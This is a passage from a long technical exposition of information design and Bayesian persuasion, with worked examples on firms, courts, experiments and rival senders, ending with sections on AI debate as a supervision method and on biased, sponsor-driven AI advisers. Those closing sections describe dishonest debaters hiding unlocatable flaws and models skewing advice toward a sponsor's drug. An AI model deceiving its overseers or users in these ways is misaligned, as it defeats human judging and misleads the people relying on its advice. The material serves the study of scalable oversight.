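| Independent messages | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0.63 | 0.40 |

(Bergemann and Morris state the private solution for x above ½ and a size of e no greater than x − ½. Except at the limit of that range, the probability that neither firm invests in the bad state would be negative. The solution with no overlap needs x + e to be at most ½, as it is here.)

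The fractions show why the best kind of message depends on e. With complements, a firm that follows the recommendations gains 0.6 whenever the state is good. The government can offset this gain by sometimes recommending investment in the bad state. A firm loses 1 from each such mistake if it invests alone but only 0.9 if the other firm invests too, so the government can induce more mistakes when the firms make them together. With substitutes, a firm gains 0.4 in the good state and loses 1 from a mistake if it invests alone or 1.1 if both invest, so the government does better when the firms make mistakes separately. In both cases, the firms' average payoff is 0, the same as if they never invested.

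The private rule for substitutes depends on the firms not comparing messages. They get different recommendations only when the state is bad, so a firm told to invest would stay out if it learned that the other firm was not.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, give bank runs and competition between producers as examples of the two cases. A depositor has more reason to run if others are running, so a regulator who wants to prevent runs does best with public messages. Producers want accurate information about demand, but each also wants to produce more when its rivals produce less. If they could choose an information structure together, they would have each producer see its own noisy signal of demand, with errors unrelated to the others'.

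A sender may also care directly about whether the players act together. Suppose the government needs only one firm to invest, and e is 0.1. In the bad state, the government can pick one firm at random and privately tell only that firm to invest. Each firm then gets the recommendation in half of the bad cases, which is below the limit of 0.6, so the firm obeys. At least one firm invests in every case, compared with only two thirds of the bad cases under the best public rule. So a sender may prefer private messages even in a game of complements.

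### Firms with information of their own

A firm that has its own information is harder to persuade. Bergemann and Morris give a single firm a signal that is right with probability q, and let the government see the signal before making its recommendation. When x is 0.5, the firm will invest without advice only if it is at least two thirds sure that the state is good.

If q is 0.6, neither result of the signal is enough on its own for the firm to invest, and the government can still get it to invest in half of the bad cases. If q is 0.8, the firm invests after any good signal, and it gets a good signal in 20 percent of bad cases. In the other 80 percent, the signal is bad, and the government can persuade the firm to invest in at most one case in eight. The firm therefore invests in at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30 percent, of bad cases.

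Bergemann and Morris prove that, in games with any number of players, giving the players more information never expands the set of outcomes a sender can produce. The sender has even less influence if it can't see the players' signals. It must then either persuade the players to report their signals truthfully or use a rule that doesn't depend on those signals.

### When the firms play the wrong equilibrium

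The figure of 0.67 for complements assumes that both firms invest when the government tells them to. They may not. After the public recommendation, each firm believes that the state is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6. If the other firm invests, investing gives it

0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0

and if the other firm stays out, investing gives it

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

So if each firm expects the other to ignore the recommendation, both are right to ignore it, and nobody ever invests.

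A slightly more accurate test was enough to remove the judge's indifference, but the government's message would have to be much more accurate. A firm that expects to invest alone needs to be more than two thirds sure of the good state. With public messages, the government can make the firm that sure only by recommending investment in fewer than half of the bad cases, instead of 67 percent.

A sender who wants a guarantee like this designs for *worst-case equilibrium selection*, which means assuming that the players will choose the equilibrium that is worst for the sender. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) gives a way to find that equilibrium when actions are complements. The method starts with nobody taking the costly action, identifies the players who would want to take it anyway, and repeats the calculation with those players taking it. It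 stops at the equilibrium with the fewest participants.

With private messages, this process can continue until both firms invest. Suppose the government shows firm 1 a green, amber or red light, and tells firm 2 only to go or to stop. In 1,000 cases, half of them good, it sends the following messages.

| Good cases | Bad cases | Firm 1 sees | Firm 2 hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 120 | Green | Go |
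| 250 | 160 | Amber | Go |
| 0 | 220 | Red | Stop |

Both firms know the rule, but neither sees the other's message. Each total below covers all the cases in which the firm gets the message.

1. Firm 1 invests after green even if it expects firm 2 to stay out, because its total is 250 × 0.5 − 120 = 5.
2. Firm 2 doesn't know whether firm 1 saw green or amber, but it knows that firm 1 invests after green. Even if firm 1 stayed out after amber, firm 2's total from going would be (250 × 0.6 − 120 × 0.9) + (250 × 0.5 − 160) = 42 − 35 = 7. So it invests.
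3. After amber, firm 1 would lose 35 by investing alone. But it knows that firm 2 has heard "go" and will invest, so its own total is 250 × 0.6 − 160 × 0.9 = 6, and it invests too.

Joint investment is now the only equilibrium, and it happens in 280 of the 500 bad cases, or 56 percent. After amber, firm 1 is only 61 percent sure of the good state and knows that firm 2 is 64 percent sure, and neither belief is high enough for a firm to invest alone. Firm 1 invests because it knows that firm 2 thinks firm 1 may have seen green. If the government showed the light to both firms, they could both stay out after amber. So in a game of complements, private messages can work better than public ones when the sender has to guard against the bad equilibrium.

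The example also shows why such a sender can't limit itself to recommending actions. Green and amber lead firm 1 to the same action, but merging them into a single "invest" would leave both firms 64 percent sure and bring back the equilibrium in which neither invests. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that restricting the sender to recommendations that players obey is harmless in every finite game of incomplete information only if the sender assumes that its preferred equilibrium will be played.

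### How much a guarantee costs

*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) works out what a sender can guarantee when players choose between two actions that are complements. It replaces obedience with a stricter condition called *sequential obedience*. The sender imagines an order, possibly random, in which the players decide to invest. Each player, without knowing her place in the order, must strictly gain from investing even if only those ahead of her invest. In the traffic-light example, firm 1 comes first in the green cases and firm 2 in the amber ones.

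Suppose each firm is equally likely to come first. It then counts on the bonus e only half the time, so the condition is

½(x + e/2) − ½p(1 − e/2) > 0, or p < 0.55/0.95 ≈ 0.58

The government can get as close to 58 percent as it likes, but no private rule can guarantee more.

| Who chooses the equilibrium | Messages | Joint investment in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Public | 67% |
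| The firms, at their least cooperative | Private | Just under 58% |
| The firms, at their least cooperative | Public | Just under 50% |

The government's best guaranteed outcome still has both firms investing or both staying out, even though their messages have to differ. Morris and colleagues prove the same for games where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching actions, provided that function and the sender's goals meet some further conditions. In the *Supplement to "Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games"* (2024), they also consider a sender who wants exactly one outcome to be possible. This sender must rule out equilibria with too much investment as well as too little, which requires sequential obedience in both directions. If the sender always prefers more investment, this problem has the same optimal value as the original one.

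Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, take a more general approach. Their sender chooses what each player believes about the state, about the others' beliefs, and so on. The sender first finds the best private information structure for each common starting belief, then uses public information to move the players between starting beliefs. The second step again uses the concave closure from Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph. The method works whether the players are assumed to play the sender's preferred equilibrium or its worst one, and under various other assumptions about play. Zeng's *Persuasion of interacting receivers* also allows any rule for selecting an equilibrium, and gives conditions under which a sender can sort its information into categories and base its disclosures on those categories.

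Some senders must communicate publicly even though their receivers have private information from other sources. A regulator announcing stress-test results to investors may be one. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, find that the policy that does best in the worst case removes all *strategic uncertainty*, meaning that every receiver knows what the others will do.

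If players would have followed the recommendations anyway, the sender loses by insisting on these guarantees. In the two-firm game, a government that switches from the 67 percent rule to the traffic lights gives up joint investment in about a tenth of bad cases. Whether it should switch depends on how likely real players are to ignore a public recommendation that they could profitably follow together.

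### Ziegler's experiment

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested the two-firm game with 432 people from laboratory subject pools in Amsterdam and Munich. The instructions described two workers choosing whether to work on a project. A computer played the government. It rematched the pairs at random in each of 60 periods and showed everyone the rule it was using. Players who stayed out got 170 points, and those who invested got the following.

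| Points from investing | Good state: alone, together | Bad state: alone, together |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 180, 210 | 70, 100 |
| Substitutes | 260, 210 | 70, 20 |

The computer always recommended investment in the good state. In the bad state, it used one of three levels of aggressiveness. Under the public rules, it sent both players the same message, while under the private rules, it told at most one player to invest in the bad state. The table shows how often it told each player to invest in the bad state and how often people followed its recommendations.

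| Rule | Complements: public, private | Substitutes: public, private | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (obedient) | 19%, 14% | 10%, 14% | 90% |
| Near the limit (obedient) | 48%, 34% | 23%, 34% | 78% |
| Too aggressive (not obedient) | 71%, 48% | 32%, 48% | 66% |

So people followed advice less often when it was less worth following, as the theory predicts. The percentages overstate how much they trusted advice to invest, because they include recommendations to stay out, which were easy to follow because players who received them could be certain that the state was bad. These recommendations made up about 43 percent of messages under the cautious rules but only about 25 percent under the aggressive ones, which exaggerates the difference in how often people followed advice. Ziegler reports similar results when only recommendations to invest are counted, so the mix of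 messages does not fully explain the pattern.

The drop from 90 to 78 percent is larger than theory predicts for risk-neutral players, since both levels satisfy the obedience constraints. But at the middle level, a player who obeyed gained less than five points on average, and most participants were averse to risk. With complements, a player's gain from investing also depended on her partner. The payoffs imply that investing under the middle public rule was worthwhile only if the partner would follow the recommendation at least 86 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under the cautious rule.

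Every obedient rule for complements had an equilibrium in which no one invested, but groups rarely seemed to play it. At the middle level, only 4 percent of groups had almost no investment. Investment still fell short of the sender's preferred equilibrium, mainly because some people in each group wouldn't follow the advice to invest. This is mild evidence against assuming the worst case, at least for pairs of strangers with small stakes who can see exactly how the sender chooses its messages. A bank run involves many more people, and each has more to lose by trusting the others.

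Public messages did better than the theory predicts. With complements, they raised investment by about 9 percentage points over private messages, compared with a predicted 3. With substitutes, the theory predicted that private messages would lead by about 4 points, but the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. The evidence for public messages' extra advantage is moderate. It was 3 points when pooled over both games and all three levels (p = 0.08), and 6 points at the middle level, where the design had the most power to detect it (p = 0.02). The evidence on obedience is clearer. Under the obedient rules, people followed public recommendations about 5 points more often than private ones that offered the same expected gain (p = 0.004), and they correctly expected others to do the same.

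Ziegler suggests two reasons. First, private rules are more complicated because a player has to work out what her partner might have heard, and people responded to them more erratically, which makes partners harder to predict. Second, people seem to dislike unequal treatment. They invested less after a private message had led them to invest in the bad state while their partner was told to stay out, but not after getting the same bad advice publicly. Differences in risk don't seem to be the reason, since people's choices didn't differ systematically between the public and private versions when Ziegler offered them gambles with the same odds and payoffs but no partner.

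In a second experiment, with 360 people, participants played the government and earned 100 points for each player who invested. They chose among the same six rules for their game. They used public messages in 55 percent of periods, and more often with complements than with substitutes, so they partly understood which kind of message suited which game. Their median choice was the middle level of aggressiveness, and when they erred, they were usually too aggressive. Human senders in cheap-talk experiments tend to reveal more than they should, but these senders, who could commit to a rule, did not.

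### Games with more than one stage

When players move one after another, the sender can also decide what later players learn about earlier moves. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) illustrates this with a game that has no hidden state. We can think of the game as a supplier making a sound or shoddy part, which a customer then accepts or rejects.

| | Customer accepts | Customer rejects |
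|---|---|---|
| Supplier makes a sound part | Supplier 2, customer 2 | Supplier less than 1, customer 1 |
| Supplier makes a shoddy part | Supplier 3, customer 0 | Supplier 1, customer 1 |

If the customer can't tell whether a part is sound, the supplier always does better by making a shoddy one, so the customer rejects it and each gets a payoff of 1. If the sender reveals the quality, the customer accepts only sound parts, so the supplier makes a sound part and each gets 2.

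A sender who wants to help the supplier can do better still. It tosses a coin and privately tells the supplier which kind of part to make. Then it tells the customer to accept if the supplier obeyed and to reject if not. A customer who is told to accept thinks the part is equally likely to be sound or shoddy, so accepting gives her 1 on average, the same as rejecting, and she obeys. A supplier told to make a shoddy part gets 3 by obeying. If told to make a sound part, the supplier gets 2 by obeying and would get only 1 by making a shoddy part, because the customer would reject it. The supplier's average payoff is 2.5, and no information structure can give more, because the customer can always get 1 by rejecting.

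The message the customer receives depends on both what the sender told the supplier to do and what the supplier did. A sender who fixed both recommendations at the start could not punish disobedience, and could achieve a payoff of only 1 for each player. Makris and Renou therefore extend Bayes correlated equilibrium by having the sender make recommendations after every possible history of play. Players must find it best to obey as long as they have obeyed so far.

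Releasing information over time can also solve the problem of the bad equilibrium. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a large population whose members choose between two actions, such as keeping money in a bank or withdrawing it, each more attractive when more people choose it. People can change their choice only at random moments, and everyone sees what the population is doing. The sender says nothing while enough people take the action it prefers. If too many abandon that action, the sender releases public information that will probably make people slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic.

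In the two-firm game, such a signal could move a belief of 0.64 up to 0.67 with probability 0.9 and down to 0.37 with probability 0.1. Above two thirds, investing is worthwhile even for someone who expects to invest alone. People choosing at 0.64 can therefore expect later movers to probably invest, which gives them a reason to invest now. That makes investing safer at slightly lower beliefs, and the sender can link many such small steps. Koh and colleagues prove that this can make the sender's favourite equilibrium the only one, so the sender loses nothing by guarding against the worst case. Their result requires a state in which the sender's preferred action is best whatever others do.

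The sender in their model also has almost no incentive to withhold the promised information, so the policy doesn't depend on commitment as the prosecutor's did. But it needs people to move at different times and see what others have done. If two firms decide once and simultaneously, the government can't respond to their choices, so it can guarantee joint investment in at most 58 percent of bad cases.

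## Rival senders addressing one receiver

In the laboratory example, the prosecutor had no opponent. Suppose the defendant now has a lawyer, whose payoff is 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction. Both sides publicly commit to tests, and either can order further tests on any case that the other's evidence leaves uncertain.

Suppose the prosecutor orders the test that gives him a 60 percent conviction rate. The lawyer can then order a perfect test for every defendant with a g report. Half of these defendants are innocent, so the conviction rate falls to 30 percent.

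One side has a reason to do this whenever the judge's belief p, after all the evidence, is strictly between 0 and 1.

- If p is at least 0.5, she convicts. A perfect test would cut the chance of conviction from 1 to p, so the lawyer orders one.
- If p is below 0.5, she acquits. A perfect test would raise the chance of conviction from 0 to p, so the prosecutor orders one.

The only equilibrium beliefs are 0 and 1, so the judge convicts the guilty 30 percent and nobody else, and her payoff rises from 0.7 to 1. Neither side would have chosen this alone, since the prosecutor would have had 60 percent of defendants convicted and the lawyer would have ordered no tests.

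Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, give this example and a general test for equilibrium. With two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium (in strategies that don't randomise over tests) exactly when no sender would gain from the receiver getting more information at any belief the outcome produces. On the graph from Kamenica and Gentzkow, each sender's payoff must touch its concave closure at every such belief. The prosecutor's payoff does so at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and the lawyer's below 0.5 and at 1, so both meet the condition only at 0 and 1.

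Partial revelation can be an equilibrium if the rivals also share an interest. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge has to decide whether his interrogators obtained the confession legally. Any evidence about their methods helps terrorist groups to train, which both lawyers dislike. If they give this harm a weight of 16 in the example's payoffs, neither lawyer wants to reveal more when the judge's belief is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. With a prior of 0.3, the judge might then end up at 0.25 with probability 0.9 and at 0.75 with probability 0.1.

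With several senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium. If one sender reveals everything, nothing the others do can change what the receiver learns. Full revelation is an equilibrium even when all the senders would prefer silence, which makes it a doubtful prediction in such cases.

### What the rivals must be able to do

The argument depends on each side being able to add whatever it likes to the other's evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state this as a condition on the available tests. Whatever the other senders reveal, each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on his own. This condition is necessary and sufficient for competition to leave the receiver with no less information than collusion would, whatever the senders' preferences. To meet it, senders generally need tests whose results can depend on the results of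 other senders' tests.

Suppose the condition fails because the lawyer has no laboratory and can only call the witness who is right 60 percent of the time. That witness would halve the conviction rate under the prosecutor's old test, so the prosecutor does better with a test that reports g for 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. A report of g then raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.6. If the witness clears the defendant, her belief falls only to 0.5, so she still convicts. The conviction rate is 50 percent and the judge's payoff is 0.8. Weak opposition helps her even though the witness never changes a verdict, but she is still far from learning the truth.

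Competition can also leave the receiver with less information than either rival would give her alone. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, construct a case with two equally likely states. One sender gains, at the other's expense, if the receiver's belief ends at exactly 0.25 or 0.75, and the other gains if it ends at 0.26 or 0.74. Each sender has a test that would move her to the beliefs he prefers, and a nearly uninformative test that moves her from 0.5 to about 0.49 or 0.51, just enough to shift a belief of 0.75 to 0.74, or the reverse. In the only equilibrium, both senders run the nearly uninformative test, and her belief stays between 0.47 and 0.53. The payoffs are contrived, but the example shows that opposed interests don't guarantee a well-informed receiver when the senders have few tests to choose from.

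Even when Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition holds, "no less information" is a weak guarantee, because two outcomes may inform the receiver about different things. Suppose she cares a lot about one question and very little about another, and two advisers with identical interests gain only if she gets the important question right and stays undecided on the minor one. There is an equilibrium in which both advisers reveal the answer to the minor question and neither reveals the answer to the important one. Neither can gain by changing what they reveal, because they can't undo the other's disclosure. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, the receiver's payoff is 0.51, compared with about 1.01 with a single adviser.

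### Opposed senders with separate laboratories

In practice, rivals often commission their own studies, with independent errors. Neither sender can then tailor a test to the other's result, so Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails. Ravindran and Cui show that full revelation usually still occurs if the senders' payoffs are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss.

In the court case, suppose the lawyer's test is sometimes inconclusive, and that the inconclusive result most favourable to him would on its own lower the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.1. The prosecutor can order a separate test that reports g for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in nine. On its own, a g raises the judge's belief to 0.79. Combined with the lawyer's best inconclusive result, it leaves her belief at 0.5, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts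 all the guilty defendants and some of the innocent ones whom the lawyer's test did not clear. The lawyer could have held convictions to 30 percent by revealing everything, so his vague test can't be part of an equilibrium. A similar argument rules out a vague test by the prosecutor.

In general, the receiver can always tell two states apart in equilibrium if some sender's payoff is nonlinear over the beliefs that put all their probability on those two states. If each test has finitely many results, full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if and only if every pair of states meets this payoff condition. When one receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, the condition almost always amounts to her preferring a different action in every state.

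Ravindran and Cui illustrate this with an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist who commission reports on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. If the politician would pass no law for a low threat, a weak law for a medium threat and a strong law for a high threat, she learns the threat level. If she would pass the strong law for both medium and high threats, the reports may not distinguish between those two, but this doesn't hurt her because she would pass the same law either way.

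The result holds for almost all payoffs even if each side can only choose how many people to include in a standard trial, provided that it could also reveal the truth outright. If payoffs are close to zero-sum, all equilibria are close to full revelation. Further from that case, the effect of disagreement is unpredictable. With separate laboratories, making two senders disagree more can produce equilibria with less information, which can't happen in Gentzkow and Kamenica's richer setting.

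Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two rivals who revealed information in turn. Together, the rivals revealed more than the single sender, and the receiver earned more, as the theory predicts. But the rivals still did not reveal full information, which Wu and Ye explain with a model in which people are more likely to make a mistake the less it lowers their payoff. This matters for the argument above because a lawyer gains less from a perfect test as the judge approaches certainty of guilt.

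### Rival experts whose words are free

When senders can neither commit nor prove what they say, a rival can only contradict them. Crawford and Sobel's finance director, who needs to know a department's budget ω, might hear from two officials who both know the figure and both want her to spend 0.04 too much. If they report at the same time and she always takes the lower figure, both can tell the truth in equilibrium, because an official who exaggerates alone changes nothing and one who understates gets even less than the honest amount.

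This equilibrium holds only if both officials know the figure exactly. If each sees it with a small independent error, his report counts only when it is the lower of the two, and in those cases he would like it to be higher, so both exaggerate.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied experts who speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the receiver gains nothing by consulting the more biased one as well, since neither has a reason to correct a figure the other has inflated. If they are biased in opposite directions, she always gains by consulting both, though she still doesn't learn everything.

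Krishna and Morgan prove that no rule gives full revelation when each expert speaks once. A rule that nearly works shows why. Suppose a department head wants to spend 0.04 more than the right amount, ω, and a treasurer, who speaks second, wants to spend 0.04 less. The director accepts the head's figure unless the treasurer objects, and then cuts it by 0.08. If the head honestly reports ω, the treasurer is indifferent between ω and ω − 0.08, so he lets the figure stand. If the head exaggerates at all, the treasurer objects. But the head can ask for ω + 0.12, expect the objection, and end up with ω + 0.04, which is what he wanted. A longer exchange, in which the experts can rebut each other, may achieve full revelation.

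Battaglini (2002) found in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that the problem can become easier when the receiver has more than one thing to decide. Suppose the director must set spending on roads and schools. One adviser wants to spend 1 unit more on roads than she does but agrees with her about schools. The other wants to spend 1 unit more on each. She asks the first adviser only for the total budget and the second only for the roads budget, then gives schools the remainder.

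The first adviser can't affect roads, because the second supplies that figure. Changing T changes only the schools budget, on which he agrees with the director, so he tells the truth. If the second adviser overstates roads by d, he takes d away from schools, and his loss is

(d − 1)² + (−d − 1)² = 2d² + 2

which is smallest when d is 0. He would like more of both, but he can only trade one against the other, so he also tells the truth.

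The director has asked each adviser about the one direction in which his bias gives him no reason to lie. With squared losses and two dimensions, she can do this whenever the two biases point along different lines, however large they are. She doesn't use one adviser's report to check the other's, so she needs no punishment for conflicting reports. The method assumes that every combination of reports describes a possible state. If budgets can't be negative, a reported total of 5 and a roads figure of 7 can't both be true, and she has to decide whom to disbelieve.

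### Rivals with incomplete evidence

Competition between senders can't reveal information that none of them can obtain. Suppose the best evidence in the court case is the original fibre test. If the prosecutor controlled what the judge heard about the result, he could group some non-matches with the matches and get 47 percent of defendants convicted. If the defence lawyer can also have the result disclosed, the judge learns whether the fibres matched. She then convicts only 28 percent of defendants, but some of those convicted are still innocent.

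Rival senders may also have different information. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know whether their own product is good but know only the prior probability that the other's is. A buyer gets a payoff of 1 from a good product, −1 from a bad one and 0 from buying nothing. Each seller commits to a reporting rule and wants only to make the sale.

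Suppose the four combinations of good and bad products are equally likely. The buyer chooses the product more likely to be good, as long as that probability is at least one half, and tosses a coin if the two look equally good. If both sellers are honest, each makes the sale with probability 3/8. Honesty is not an equilibrium, however, because a seller who always praises his product sells whenever his rival admits to a bad one, which happens half the time.

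Teja and colleagues give the exact condition under which a seller does at least as well by staying credible as by bluffing. If a fair coin decides the sale when both products are good, half the probability that both are good must be at least as large as the probability that only a given seller's product is good. A seller who gives up his credibility loses his share of the sales when both are good, and that loss must be at least as large as what he could gain by bluffing against a weak rival.

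The buyer can do better by committing to a different response. In Teja and colleagues' main example, her probability of buying from a seller is

Pr(only his product is good) + ½ Pr(both are good)

calculated from her posterior. In the case above, a seller who praises everything now makes a sale only half the time when his rival admits to a bad product, and a quarter of the time when the rival's is good. His overall chance is again 3/8. The formula is linear in the buyer's beliefs, and those beliefs average to the prior, so no reporting rule can change his chance. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium for any prior that gives every combination some probability, and it gives the buyer the highest payoff she could get.

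The weakness is that the sellers are always indifferent, so every other reporting rule is an equilibrium too. Teja and colleagues' conditions also allow a stricter buyer, who buys only when the reports establish the quality of both products and tosses a coin if both are good. An honest seller then loses sales by becoming vague. But if one seller reveals nothing, the other can't make a sale either, so it is still an equilibrium for both to reveal nothing. In both versions the buyer must commit to the buying rule, because a buyer who is 60 percent sure that a product is good would rather have it than refuse.

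### What concealment costs the receiver

When each sender controls only his own information, the senders may not reveal everything. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) measures the receiver's resulting loss by the *price of concealment*, which is her payoff under full information divided by her payoff in equilibrium.

In the running example, N candidates compete for one job. Each is excellent (quality 1) with probability 1/N and poor (quality 0) otherwise. The candidates commit to what they will disclose, and the employer hires the one with the highest expected quality. If everyone else reveals the truth, a candidate does best to reveal nothing, because she gets the job whenever all the others turn out to be poor. If nobody reveals anything, a candidate gains by occasionally admitting that she is poor, because her expected quality is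 then slightly higher than the others' whenever she makes no such admission.

In the symmetric equilibrium, a candidate's expected quality after disclosure is below s with probability s^(1/(N−1)), so all N − 1 rivals are below s with probability s. A candidate's chance of getting the job therefore rises linearly with her expected quality, so she cannot gain by spreading the employer's beliefs differently. The formula gives the employer the following payoffs.

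| Candidates | No information | Equilibrium | Full information | Price of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| Very many | Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

Competition gives the employer most of the benefit of full information. Here, the shortfall grows with N because each candidate is less likely to be excellent when there are more candidates. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, instead keep each candidate's prospects fixed and find that disclosure increases with the number of rivals and becomes complete in the limit.

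Banerjee and colleagues prove that the employer gets at least 1/22.19 of the possible benefit, even if candidates differ in their prospects and in how they value the job, and even if the employer hires several of them. This guarantee is loose, since it allows the employer to lose more than 95% of the benefit. If candidates are identical and care only about being hired, the employer gets at least a quarter, and in some examples gets only half. The guarantee requires candidates' qualities to be independent and never negative. If a bad choice can do harm, no minimum share is guaranteed.

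### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a four-step game that uses rivalry to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them.

1. A person asks a question.
2. Two AI systems each give an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The person decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

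The payoffs are zero-sum, as in the court case, but making a statement doesn't itself change them, and the judge can't check most of the statements. Ravindran and Cui's result assumes that either sender could reveal the whole truth to the receiver without help, so it doesn't apply directly here.

Irving and colleagues rely instead on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters are asked for the sum of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of the numbers. If one debater gives a false total, her opponent asks her for the totals of the two halves. At least one of these must be false if they add up to her answer, so the opponent picks a false one and asks her to split it again. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge can see that she has misstated it. Lying is harder here because the liar has to defend every step, and her opponent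 needs to find only one false total in each round.

In the idealised theory of debate, if both debaters played perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation took an astronomically long time. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could select pixels but not falsify them, so the experiment tested competition with provable evidence, not with free talk.

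The main objection is that the honest debater may be unable to find the bad step. In the example, she has to add up the numbers herself to know which half is false. For harder questions, the original theory allowed her an exponentially long computation, which no real system could run. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules that limit the honest side's work. One debater sets out a computation step by step, including any steps that call for human judgement, and the other challenges a step for the judge to check. The computation the honest debater needs to win grows only moderately with the length of the task, even against an opponent with exponentially more. This answers the objection for tasks with a manageable step-by-step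 solution. It doesn't help when the honest side knows a conclusion is doubtful but can't locate the error in the argument for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to find a flaw. The prover must then pick an estimate that she says is wrong, and the debate continues on the corresponding claim.

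Suppose an argument is correct only if all 100 of its steps are, and one step is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being correct. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, but she knows no more about the individual steps than the estimator does.

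The same tactic could defeat an honest prover whose 100 steps are all true. A dishonest estimator could again say 99 percent for each, and the judge might not be able to tell 99 percent from 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Under that assumption, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. A long chain in which every link must hold isn't stable, so the honest side needs an argument with enough independent support to survive small doubts about each part.

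## Misaligned AI advisers competing for one user

In a debate, each AI system's only goal is to win. A company that offers advice through an AI model often cares more about what the user does next, such as which drug a doctor prescribes. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when several such companies will give a user good advice even though she couldn't trust any of them alone. Their game has four steps.

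1. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which gives the probability of every reply its model might make at each point in a conversation. It does this by deploying a model with fixed weights.
2. The user finds out how the models behave, then decides how she will question them and act on their answers.
3. Chance determines the state. The user sees some information about it, and the models all see some other information.
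4. She talks to each model separately and chooses an action.

The providers choose their rules at the same time, expecting the user to respond in her own best interest. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium among the providers. Each provider is like the prosecutor with a laboratory, except that it has rivals and its messages can depend on what the user asks.

### Biases that cancel

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) provider i's payoff, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The main assumption is that some weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

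|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. So a weighted combination of the providers' payoffs must follow the user's payoff to within ε, even if no single provider's does. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a doctor has to choose between drugs A and B, and gets 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Firm A and firm B each offer her a model. Each firm gets the doctor's payoff, plus 2 if she prescribes its drug or minus 2 if she prescribes its rival's. (These payoffs go beyond the 0-to-1 scale, which makes no difference when ε is 0.)

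| | Patient needs A: doctor prescribes A, B | Patient needs B: doctor prescribes A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Firm A | 3, −2 | 2, −1 |
| Firm B | −1, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Average of the firms | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each firm wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug to every patient, but the average of the two firms' payoffs equals the doctor's, so ε is 0. Suppose 40 percent of patients need A and the rest need B. Without advice, the doctor prescribes B to everyone and is right 60 percent of the time. If only firm A offers a model, the model recommends A for every patient who needs it and for two thirds of those who don't. The doctor then prescribes A to 80 percent of patients and is still right only 60 percent of the time. If only firm B offers a model, it gives her no information. With both models, she prescribes the right drug to every patient in every equilibrium.

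The biases don't have to be equally strong. If they were 4 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, weights of 1/5 and 4/5 would cancel them. But each firm has to care at least a little about the patient, so that something is left once the biases have cancelled. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer don't meet this requirement. Any weighted combination of their payoffs depends only on the verdict, so it can't follow the payoff of a judge who cares whether the defendant is guilty. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, which makes the guarantee empty. (The judge learns the truth in that case because each side can add any test it likes to the other's.)

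### Why misleading the doctor can't be an equilibrium

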